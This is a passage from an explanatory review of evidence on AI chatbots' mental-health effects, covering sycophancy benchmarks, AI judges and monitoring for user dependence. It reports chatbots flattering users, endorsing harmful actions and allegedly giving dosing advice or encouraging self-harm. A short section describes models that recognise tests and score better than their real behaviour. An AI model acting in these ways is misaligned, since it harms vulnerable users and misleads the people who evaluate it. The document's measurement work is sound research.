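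Press reports in October 2026 made stronger claims. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covered a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The headline included the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". According to the article, the paper draws on existing research and links emotional relationships with chatbots to severe outcomes, including addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. It also mentions possible benefits, such as less loneliness in the short term. A review can combine correlational studies and case reports, but that doesn't prove that chatbots cause these outcomes.

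### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

A single case can prove that something is dangerous if the cause is unmistakable, as when children suffocated during rebirthing therapy. Harm from a conversation is rarely so clear. A case report can document that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply and that the person then got worse, and it can suggest how one led to the other, but it can't show how often this happens or, usually, what would have happened without the chatbot.

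Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, alleging that a chatbot reinforced a relative's suicidal thoughts. The fact that someone confided in a chatbot shortly before suicide proves little by itself. Health Tech World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact* (2025) put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 810 million. If they die by suicide at the worldwide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, around 73,000 would die that way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have confided in it shortly before. But with so many expected deaths, hundreds of additional ones would be hard to notice in national statistics.

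OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. Diel and colleagues cite its estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them became distressed because of ChatGPT.

The content of a conversation is better evidence than its timing. If a log shows a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the reply was dangerous whether or not it changed what the person did. Lawsuits can be valuable because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents that researchers would never see. These records may also show whether the company knew about a problem and how it responded.

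A complaint, however, gives only the plaintiff's account. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, from October 2026, describes a lawsuit by a 39-year-old man from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The logs could confirm what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether its advice made him ill, since he was already asking about treatment for his mental health.

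If a case like this reaches a verdict, the court decides whether the company is legally responsible for one person's injury. Many cases settle first, without a finding. Court records also can't be used to weigh harms against benefits, because people don't sue when a chatbot helps them. Chung and colleagues (2026), who studied harms reported in the media, conclude that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can show whether the reports reflect a real pattern of clinical risk.

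### How good a guide is the evidence from therapy?

There is little direct evidence about AI assistants. How well the findings on therapy apply to them depends on which difference between therapy and assistants matters most in a given case.

Clinical evidence is a poor guide to how chatbots affect people who use them for everyday problems. A therapist and patient usually agree on what they are trying to change, such as how often the patient has panic attacks. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry text from her sister may have no disorder, and a depression questionnaire would miss most of what she gained or lost. Clinical evidence is a better guide when someone uses a chatbot to try to recover from depression, though the chatbot may still work differently from a therapist. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill, in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, point out that patients in therapy make progress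 by practising skills themselves, and worry that people will let a chatbot do this work for them.

Chatbots also talk to people without assessing them first. Therapists can steer patients away from unsuitable treatments, and trials exclude many of those at greatest risk. Kuta and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone having psychiatric treatment. Overall deterioration rates from trials are therefore a less reliable guide to chatbots' effects, since their users range from perfectly well to acutely psychotic. But findings about which people a treatment harms are more useful. If debriefing slows recovery mainly in people who are already very distressed, that matters more for chatbots, because nobody keeps such people away from them.

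People can talk to a chatbot far more than patients in the therapy literature talk to a therapist. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it, roughly the length of seven therapy sessions. The people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged many times more messages. Trials of weekly therapy provide almost no evidence about use on that scale. There is better evidence on frequent reassurance, because much of the clinical research on it concerns people who ask their relatives for it every day, with no agreed limit.

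Therapy trials measure people before and after treatment, but chatbot use often has no clear end, so whether someone seems to have improved may depend on which week researchers choose. Clinical results are therefore a less reliable guide to the effects of chatbots, especially to what happens when support stops. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests treating the sudden withdrawal of a chatbot partly as a matter of consumer protection, and warns that it could be riskier for the rare user with a delusional attachment to one.

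Therapy's deterioration rates probably understate the risk from supportive AI, because a good therapist may notice when a patient gets worse and change course. The self-guided online courses for depression are a closer match because they also had no clinician, though their content was fixed, unlike an AI's responses.

Chatbots compare better on access. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is waiting for care or going without it. Comparisons with untreated people are therefore a better guide here than they would be for choosing between two therapies, although a waiting list is a weak control group for judging a treatment. SmarterArticles cites World Health Organization figures showing that in low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety get any care. In England, by contrast, the median wait for the NHS's talking therapies is 21 days, so a chatbot is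 more likely to replace effective treatment.

Finally, clinical experience is a worse guide to how far a single error can spread and how long evidence stays valid. Therapists make their mistakes separately, whereas an update to a model can change how it replies to hundreds of millions of people within days, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. A correction can spread just as quickly, though, while retraining thousands of therapists takes years. An old trial of a therapy remains useful because the treatment manual may stay much the same for decades, but the participants who used ChatGPT in the trial by Kuta and colleagues were mostly talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

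### What a small rise would mean at scale

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* argues for judging assistants by their effect on whole communities. An invented example shows why a change too small to notice in a clinic could matter. It rests on four assumptions:

- An assistant has 810 million users.
- A quarter of them use it for emotional support. This is the low end of the range of 25% to 50% given in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, which comes from surveys in a few wealthy countries and may be too high for the world as a whole.
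- Over three months, 10% of these people would deteriorate without the assistant.
- With the assistant, 10.1% do.

A quarter of the 810 million users is 202.5 million people. If the assistant makes 0.1% of them worse, that is about 200,000 people. If only a tenth of users wanted emotional support, the number would be 81,000. The 10% starting rate doesn't affect either result.

A small increase in harm would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 10% to 10.1%, a trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group. The largest trials described so far had around 2,000 in total. They could detect a large rise, but hundreds of thousands of people could be worse off even if these trials detected no rise.

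This example does not show that assistants do harm. If the rate with the assistant were 9.9%, the same arithmetic would mean 200,000 fewer people deteriorating. As in therapy, a lower overall rate could hide some harm. If the assistant protected 2% of these users and made another 1% deteriorate, it would protect about 4 million people and harm 2 million. Users as a group would be better off, but the developer would still have good reason to find out who the 2 million were and what went wrong for them.

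## How can sycophancy be measured?

Researchers can measure sycophancy by counting how often a chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. They can send it thousands of questions in a day, so this is much easier than running a trial large enough to detect a small rise in deterioration. The count doesn't show whether anyone was harmed, but developers can check it before they release a model. Researchers disagree mainly about which replies to count.

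### Adding a wrong belief to a question

The simplest tests add a user's false belief to questions with known answers and count how many more the model gets wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested their warm models this way. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong without the false beliefs and 25 wrong with them, the 15 extra errors measure its sycophancy, and the other 10 are ordinary mistakes.

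Testers can also pressure a model by adding doubt, an appeal to authority or a specific wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions, as Sinha does in *SycoBench-600*. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five main approaches to measuring sycophancy, one of which has users describe themselves in the prompt.

A model could pass such tests by never changing its mind, so Sinha also checks whether it accepts corrections that are right. In SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues (2025), models gave way to users who disputed their answers in 58.2% of cases, but in about three-quarters of those cases the model moved to the correct answer. Klem and Peters (2026) cite the full 58.2% as evidence of sycophancy in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*.

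Models also change their answers without any pressure, because their replies to the same question can vary. Asking every question twice without stating a false belief shows how much of the change is random.

A model is sometimes right to be swayed by a user. If someone who repairs boilers thinks the valve is faulty, that opinion is evidence. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Atwell and colleagues that counts only the part of a model's shift toward the user's view that exceeds what Bayes' rule would justify. This method works even when nobody knows the right answer, but the tester has to decide how much weight the user's opinion deserved.

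Factual tests of sycophancy are the most common. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with factual errors and only 11 covered open validation of emotions. A model that does well on factual tests might still tell every user who has quarrelled with a sister that the sister is to blame.

### Arguing until the model gives way

Some models resist pressure from a user at first but give in later. Hong and colleagues (2025) therefore press a model over several turns, recording when it first abandons its position and how often it switches. Suppose a user insists for five turns that money from a friend was a gift, though the friend called it a loan in their messages. A model that gives in on the second turn yields more easily than one that holds out until the fifth, but a test based only on the final reply would score them the same.

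Counting reversals can miss a model that gives way gradually. It might move from "this was a loan" to "it was probably a loan" to "people can see these things differently." One solution is to score how sycophantic each reply is. Kirgis and colleagues, whose work Klem and Peters summarise, did this in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, on a scale with a maximum of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in the ChatGPT app and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. That is a large improvement, but the scores were based mainly on open praise, so they may have missed quieter forms of agreement.

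### How often assistants endorse what users did

Personal advice has no answer key. To measure sycophancy there, Cheng and colleagues used the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that clearly affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that clearly affirm it + replies that clearly don't)

They applied it to 11 models, using three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist
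- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum described earlier, in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pretending to have sent some documents

The researchers asked each model for a one-word verdict on the forum posts. For the other two sets, they used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply endorsed the action.

On the advice questions, GPT-4o's own replies affirmed the user's action 577 times and clearly declined to 55 times, an affirmation rate of 91.3% (577 ÷ 632). The human answers affirmed the action 369 times and declined to 574 times, a rate of 39.1%.

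The published paper reports that models endorsed users' actions 48% more than humans did on these questions, meaning 48 percentage points more. In the appendix to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the 11 models' endorsement rates average 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A relative increase of 48% would have put the average at only 58%. The Decoder also reports the results in points above the human baseline, ranging from 38 to 55. The paper's headline figure of 49% is probably in percentage points too.

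Models sided with the poster on 51% of the forum posts. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers had picked posts whose top comment blamed the poster. Other people reading the same posts would have defended some of the posters. On average, models endorsed harmful actions 47% of the time, with no human answers for comparison.

The formula leaves out replies that take no clear stance, which are the majority. GPT-4o's 91.3% excludes 2,349 of its 2,981 classified replies to the advice questions. When all replies are counted, GPT-4o endorsed the user's action in 19% of them, compared with 12% for humans. By this count, two of the 11 models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, no longer clearly exceeded the human rate.

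The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. On the harmful actions, GPT-5 endorsed the action in 57% of the replies that took a clear stance, and Gemini in 25%. But GPT-5 took a clear stance in only 8% of its replies. As a share of all replies, GPT-5 endorsed the action 4% of the time and Gemini 9%.

Cheng and colleagues dropped the unclear replies because human annotators often couldn't agree on whether a reply was an implicit endorsement or neutral. For example, if someone asks how to word a cruel message and a chatbot simply helps, it may be endorsing the message without saying so. Annotators agreed 84% of the time when judging only whether a reply clearly approved, but only 49% when they also had to sort the unclear replies. When the researchers counted implicit endorsements too, every model still endorsed more than humans did. The finding that these models were more approving than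 the human advisers is therefore fairly solid, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how endorsement is defined.

### Validation, vagueness and unchallenged assumptions

An assistant can spare a user's feelings without endorsing anything the user did. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. The table shows three of the benchmark's four measures, applied to the same advice questions.

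| Measure | What counts | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Telling users that their feelings or perspective make sense | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them | 88% | 60% |

A model's score is its rate minus the human rate, so a score of zero means it behaves like the average human adviser. The researchers also tested statements with a built-in assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". They had no human replies to these and used 50% as the baseline. Models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

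Lower sycophancy scores are not always better. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate, it accepted users' framing 58 percentage points less often than humans did. Humans accepted it 60% of the time, so GPT-4o must have challenged almost everyone. Its validation score, however, went up. An assistant that questions every assumption would be exhausting to talk to, and the instruction evidently didn't teach GPT-4o when to challenge users.

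The same measures can help trace where sycophancy comes from. The researchers scored pairs of replies to advice questions in data that developers use to teach models what people prefer. The preferred replies were validating 38% of the time, and the rejected ones 33%. The difference is small, but training can amplify a small preference, as the student's case showed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies ELEPHANT to models at successive stages of training. Before post-training, many replies were too garbled to interpret. Such replies don't validate anyone, so they could make a model look less sycophantic. The study therefore also reports rates for coherent, relevant replies alone.

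### Presenting the same dispute from each side

ELEPHANT's fourth measure checks whether a model takes the side of whoever is asking. The researchers started with 1,591 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and each model judged the two versions separately. A model counts as sycophantic on a pair if it tells both people they are not at fault. On average, the 11 models did so in 48% of pairs.

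Klem and Peters give an example in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". If a model tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, its answers were probably influenced by who was telling the story.

This test depends less on Reddit's verdict being right, because only inconsistency counts against the model. Its responses can fault either the mother or the teenager, as long as they fault the same person in both versions.

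But a model can get a bad score without being sycophantic. Each model could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so the only way to indicate that neither person had done anything wrong was to clear both. The rewriting can also change the facts a little, since "much-needed" gives a reason to sympathise with the mother that is missing from the teenager's version. A generally lenient model will also score badly. A model that answered "not at fault" at random 70% of the time, regardless of the post, would clear both people in 49% of pairs, almost exactly the average for the 11 models.

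The score does not penalize harshness, however, so a model that told everyone they were at fault would get a perfect score. Testers can detect both problems by also reporting how often a model blames both people and how often it blames the same person twice.

Reasoning may reduce this inconsistency. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem before answering, and found less of it.

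### Do the tests agree with each other?

The two studies led by Cheng tested the same 11 models in 2025, so their results can be set side by side.

| Model | Endorses user's action (advice questions) | Endorses harmful actions | Clears both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 40% |
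| Mistral-7B | 77% | 24% | 49% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 57% | 67% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 59% | 68% |
| Humans | 39% | – | – |

Claude and Gemini did comparatively well on all three measures, and DeepSeek did badly on all three. Other models' results depended on the test. Qwen, for example, endorsed harmful actions least often, but in most disputes it told both sides that they were not at fault.

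Factual and social tests can disagree even more. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. OpenAI reported that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, yet Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 still scored high on ELEPHANT. OpenAI's claim could be true of one kind of sycophancy and not another. Calling a model "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless the developer names the test.

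### Do people get the model that researchers test?

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets programs send prompts directly to a model. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add instructions, safety filters or memory.

Klem and Peters compared the two routes for four models in a November 2026 study. They adapted ELEPHANT, using 1,000 of the posts in which Reddit had blamed the poster and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic across all four measures.

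| Model | Through the API | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

These are raw rates with no human baseline subtracted, so they aren't comparable with the ELEPHANT scores above. But they show that API tests can underestimate the sycophancy ordinary users see. Claude's criticism was vague or softened 31 percentage points more often in the consumer product than through the API.

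DeepSeek was the exception, clearing both sides of a dispute 82% of the time through the API but only 43% of the time on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may partly explain this, but both versions come from the same Chinese company, so culture alone can't account for the difference. Their study can't show which feature of each product was responsible.

They also sent every prompt to each consumer product three times. On the three measures that needed a judge, all three replies to a prompt got the same label only 76% of the time. Averages over 1,000 prompts were stable, but two people who describe the same problem to the same assistant may get noticeably different advice.

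### Tests built from clinical cases

The tests so far mostly involve everyday disputes. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with 18 reported cases in which chatbots seemed to have contributed to severe harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.

The researchers used GPT-5 to summarise what the chatbot did in each of the 18 cases and what followed, then to write new scenarios with the same pattern for users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In one case, a man had become attached to a chatbot and turned his anger on his family and the police when the service changed. In one of the new scenarios, a teenager argues with caregivers about screen time and the chatbot takes the teenager's side. GPT-5 wrote five scenarios per case for each of 24 demographic groups,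 for a total of 2,160.

Each simulated user got worse over three to five stages based on clinical models of how such conditions develop. Four models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, replied to every user. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 53% of the replies as helpful, 10% as neutral and 37% as making things worse.

The 37% figure doesn't mean that 37% of chatbot replies harm vulnerable people, because the researchers built the scenarios around known failures and the simulated users' messages followed a planned decline. With no real users, the judge could only predict each reply's effect. It also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, which the model that wrote the reply had seen in full. A sentence such as "you know what you need to do" could be encouraging or dangerous depending on what came before.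 The staged design is still valuable because it can show when in a decline a model's replies start to go wrong.

The *Nature Medicine* audit of 810 conversations described earlier found that chatbots frequently amplified psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). The audit covered nine chatbots, with an average of 90 conversations each, divided among several kinds of user. It is therefore more useful for finding general patterns than for ranking chatbots for people with a particular condition.

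Clinical tests are closer to the situations that worry therapists than tests based on forum disputes are. They also measure more than sycophancy, since a reply can make things worse by being cold or missing a sign of danger.

### Would a good therapist fail the test?

A good therapist might well score as sycophantic on ELEPHANT's validation measure. The human answers used as the baseline validated the person asking only 22% of the time, so a therapist who acknowledged the client's feelings in every reply, as Linehan's approach encourages, would score 78 points above it. The highest score among the 11 models was 59. Therapists also tend to ask questions before giving advice, which might count as indirectness.

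Part of the problem is the baseline of human answers, which came largely from popular Reddit comments. Reddit users may upvote blunt replies that nobody would want from a counsellor. One answer told the person asking that they were toxic, selfish and deluded. Votes are a reasonable guide to whether people think someone behaved badly, but not to which reply would help that person.

Experts disagree about which kinds of support are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers in the field, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. The respondents generally recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but were divided over softened feedback and the avoidance of criticism.

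A better test would score the validation of feelings, beliefs and actions separately. A model could then tell the student that it hurts to be ignored without losing points, but it would lose points for telling her that her friends had dropped her. The paired replies in FIGS, described earlier, serve a similar purpose.

### How far can an AI judge be trusted?

People can't read tens of thousands of replies, so most of these studies use a model to score them. In the ELEPHANT study, GPT-4o matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each measure, but the remaining errors can distort the results.

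Suppose that humans validate people in 20% of replies and a chatbot does so in 80%. If the judge is wrong 17% of the time in both directions, it will report about 30% for the humans and 70% for the chatbot, so a real gap of 60 points will look like 40. Random errors like these make differences between models look smaller, but a judge that misreads one style more than another can create a difference that isn't there. For example, it might mistake a chatbot's long, polite disagreement for approval.

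GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it wrote the reversed accounts of the disputes. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used other models as judges. The results are therefore less likely to come from GPT-4o favouring its own replies, though different models could still make the same mistakes when judging.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. A forum post followed by an instruction to answer with one of two abbreviations doesn't look much like a message from a worried person. The ELEPHANT prompts have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. A model could then improve its score without becoming more willing to disagree with its users.

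Testers can reduce this risk by writing new prompts and keeping them private. They can also have a model continue real conversations, as Anthropic did when it compared Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.5. Real conversations look less like tests, but outside researchers can rarely get them, and the people who wrote them may not want strangers to read them.

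## How can dependence and worsening be detected in a user over time?

Finding out whether a user is getting worse requires measuring the same person repeatedly, as some therapists already do. Tests of sycophancy score individual replies, so a chatbot could pass every test while a user got steadily worse for a month, because each reply might look harmless.

### How therapists get a warning

In routine outcome monitoring, clients fill in a short questionnaire before every session, and software alerts the therapist if a client is improving less than expected. One of the most studied systems uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which takes five to ten minutes and covers symptoms, relationships, work and quality of life. Higher scores mean more distress, and a change of at least 14 points counts as reliable.

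In *Presidential address*, Lambert explains how researchers estimated patients' expected progress in therapy. They sorted the records of 11,492 patients into 50 groups by starting score and fitted a recovery curve to each group's later scores. The curves fall quickly at first, then flatten as progress slows. The software compares each new client with the curve for people who started at about the same level.

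Suppose a woman starts therapy with a score of 80. By the fourth session, similar patients average 72, with 15% of them above 86 and 10% above 90. If she scores 75 at that session, her therapist sees a green signal. A score of 88 brings a yellow warning, and 92 brings a red one, which means the therapist should consider changing the treatment.

The system flags about 88% of the clients who go on to deteriorate, but only about one in five flagged clients does so. Without it, therapists miss far more of the clients who deteriorate. In one study, 40 therapists predicted the outcomes of 550 clients, knowing that about 8% were likely to deteriorate. They named three clients and were right about one, but missed 39 others who deteriorated. Lambert reports that the software caught 77% of those who got worse, using scores from the same three weeks. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients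 at risk*, Hannan and colleagues' account of the study, gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. The software has an advantage because the same questionnaire is used to predict deterioration and to measure it.

### Did the warnings prevent deterioration?

Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart pooled six trials with 6,151 patients in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*. The table covers only patients the software flagged.

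| Who got feedback | Flagged patients | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 318 | 20.1% |
| Therapist | 427 | 13.6% |
| Therapist and patient | 222 | 15.8% |
| Therapist, with problem-solving tools | 415 | 11.3% |

The tools help a therapist check the working alliance and the patient's motivation and social support, and suggest what to do about any problem.

Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) give more dramatic figures in *Negative effects in psychotherapy*. They write that monitoring can cut deterioration from 23.2% to 15.2%, and that adding problem-solving tools can cut it to 8.5%. They don't specify which clients these figures describe, but they are almost certainly those whom software had flagged as potential failures. The first two figures come from a trial of 1,020 clients by Lambert, Whipple and colleagues (2002), *Enhancing psychotherapy outcomes via providing feedback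 on client progress*, in which feedback improved outcomes only for flagged clients. A rate of 23.2% would also be extraordinary for a whole clinic, where 5 to 10% is usual.

The 8.5% comes from a different trial, in which therapists chose which flagged patients would get the tools. They may have chosen the more promising ones. In the pooled data, patients whose therapists had the tools deteriorated less often than those whose therapists had feedback alone, but chance could explain the difference.

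In the pooled data for all 6,151 patients, flagged or not, 6.1% deteriorated without feedback and 4.7% with some form of it. That is a much smaller benefit than a fall from 23.2% to 8.5%, and the 6.1% and 4.7% aren't directly comparable because the two most recent trials had no group without feedback. Lambert also part-owns the company that holds the copyright on the questionnaire.

de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, reviewed a wider range of systems. In the 26 studies that reported deterioration, the average rate was 5.4% without feedback and 4.6% with it, and the effect was not statistically significant. Feedback did slightly improve symptoms and reduce dropout.

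How much a warning helps seems to depend on what the therapist can do with it. Among flagged patients in the review, feedback with problem-solving tools improved symptoms by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 for raw scores alone. In one Dutch trial, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their patients benefited.

One trial found that telling patients about their own poor progress helped, but two later trials did not, and the pooled deterioration rate was no lower when patients were told too than when only the therapist knew. This is a problem for chatbots because a warning about a user would often go only to that user.

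Chatbots would also need their own recovery curves. A company could ask volunteers to complete a weekly questionnaire and build the curves from thousands of people with similar starting scores. But if a chatbot slowed everyone's recovery a little, the curves would include that harm, so the system would flag nobody for it.

### Questionnaires about dependence on AI

A distress score can't show whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot, so researchers have written separate questionnaires to measure dependence. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with five statements that people rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Two of them were "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". The second sounds more like a statement about a romantic partner, and someone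 who can't cut down on their chatbot use could still disagree with it because the wording is so dramatic.

Their separate list of 11 statements on problematic use is closer to everyday behaviour. It covers failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, lost interest in other activities, and lying to family, friends or therapists about use. These statements fit the definition of emotional dependence better than the emotional statements do, because they concern loss of control and damage to daily life.

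The Large Language Models Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) has 12 items and separates dependence on an AI for tasks from dependence on it as a companion. The task items include "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and the companion items include "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports scores between 0.46 and 0.64 for how well items such as these fit with the rest of their part of the scale, where 0.3 is the usual minimum and 0.5 or more is strong.

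Those figures show that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, but not that high scorers are worse off. Another item in the companion part is that the AI "adds to my social life", which would be a benefit if true. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) similarly describes a scale with the item "I regard this AI as my emotional companion", which a contented user might agree with for years.

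Scales may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 called themselves dependent, but their scores on existing measures did not indicate dependence. They used chatbots more often than the others and were more likely to have increased their use.

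This doesn't prove the scales are wrong. Participants mostly described dependence as constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing work to the chatbot. Even those who called themselves dependent typically disagreed that they used chatbots to manage their feelings. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may be right to feel dependent, but that dependence isn't emotional. To validate a scale of emotional dependence, researchers would have to show that high scorers later find it harder to cut down, or see less of their friends, than low scorers do.

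### What classifiers find in chat logs

Questionnaires require people to notice a problem and admit it. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can instead look for signs of the problem in what they write. Today's classifiers are often language models that follow written criteria.

OpenAI and MIT used classifiers to study emotional use of ChatGPT. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before. The heaviest users' conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

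A pet name is weak evidence of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in practice, uses a classifier that is instructed not to count affectionate language as dependence if the user is functioning normally. A conversation of more than 100 messages doesn't count by itself either, and neither does long emotional discussion with someone who still has other support. Requests for reassurance about decisions belong to a separate category. These rules are sensible, but a classifier can apply them only to what the user mentions. It can't tell whether someone who never writes about friends has none or just talks about other things.

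In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction between behaviour and harm. They studied 114 Character.AI and Replika transcripts donated by 110 adults. Human annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for signs that the relationship had harmed the user. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but harm was visible in only 10.5%. Therefore, at least five out of six transcripts with such behaviour contained no visible harm.

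Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one of the set-ups the researchers tried. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of several set-ups makes the results look better, and some behaviours came from too few users to show whether the method would work elsewhere. The researchers had also removed 41 role-play transcripts by hand, since a character's despair may not be the user's, and an automatic system would have to make that distinction without their help.

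The study shows more about detecting dependence than about how it develops, because half of the donors whose files had usable timestamps had chat histories covering no more than a few hours.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or emotional reliance in a given week. The table gives these shares, along with numbers of people that assume 800 million weekly users, a figure Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

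| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The same 1.2 million people might show strong attachment every week, or different people might do so for a week or two each.

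The figures also don't show what caused anyone's distress. The share of users showing distress could rise because ChatGPT was making people worse, because more people in distress had started using it, or because users had become more open with it. Similarly, the figure for attachment to ChatGPT doesn't show whether the attached users would be better off without it, equally lonely, or attached to another app.

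The share could also change because the classifier changed. OpenAI warns that its estimates may shift substantially as its methods improve, and that future figures may not be comparable. In May 2026, it announced better detection of risks that build up over time, but gave no new estimates of how many users are affected.

### Which warning signs have researchers tested?

A monitoring system would be most useful if it detected a change before the user was in serious trouble. Several warning signs seem plausible, but none has anything like the OQ-45's record of predicting who will get worse.

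| Possible sign | What research has tested |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests for reassurance | Nguyen and colleagues found repeated support seeking in companion chats, but not whether it predicts worse anxiety |
| More use at night | Apparently untested in logs, although Fang and colleagues asked people about lost sleep |
| Withdrawal from other people | OpenAI looks for attachment at the expense of relationships, but gives no accuracy figures |
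| Growing certainty about a false belief | Mehta and colleagues modelled how delusional messages followed one another in 19 people's logs, but did not test a warning system |
| More frequent use | Milton and colleagues linked it to people calling themselves dependent, but in a single survey |

Night-time use would be the easiest sign to measure, since it needs only timestamps. However, it would wrongly flag some people, such as a nurse who moves to night shifts or the parent of a newborn. Comparing people with their own past behaviour would avoid flagging those who have always stayed up late, but it would still flag the nurse and the parent, because their habits have changed.

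Combinations of signs are probably more informative than single signs. It means little if the man who feared a brain tumour asks about his headaches again, but it would be more worrying if he asked every night for three weeks, slept less and stopped mentioning his friends. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend acting on recurring patterns that compound each other rather than on isolated signals.

To test these signs, researchers could recruit a few thousand volunteers who agree to share their logs and complete a weekly questionnaire on depression and anxiety. They could then check whether signs in the first month predicted who got worse in the second. They should choose the thresholds using one group of volunteers and test them on another, because the thresholds may otherwise fit only the first group.

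### Why most alarms would be false

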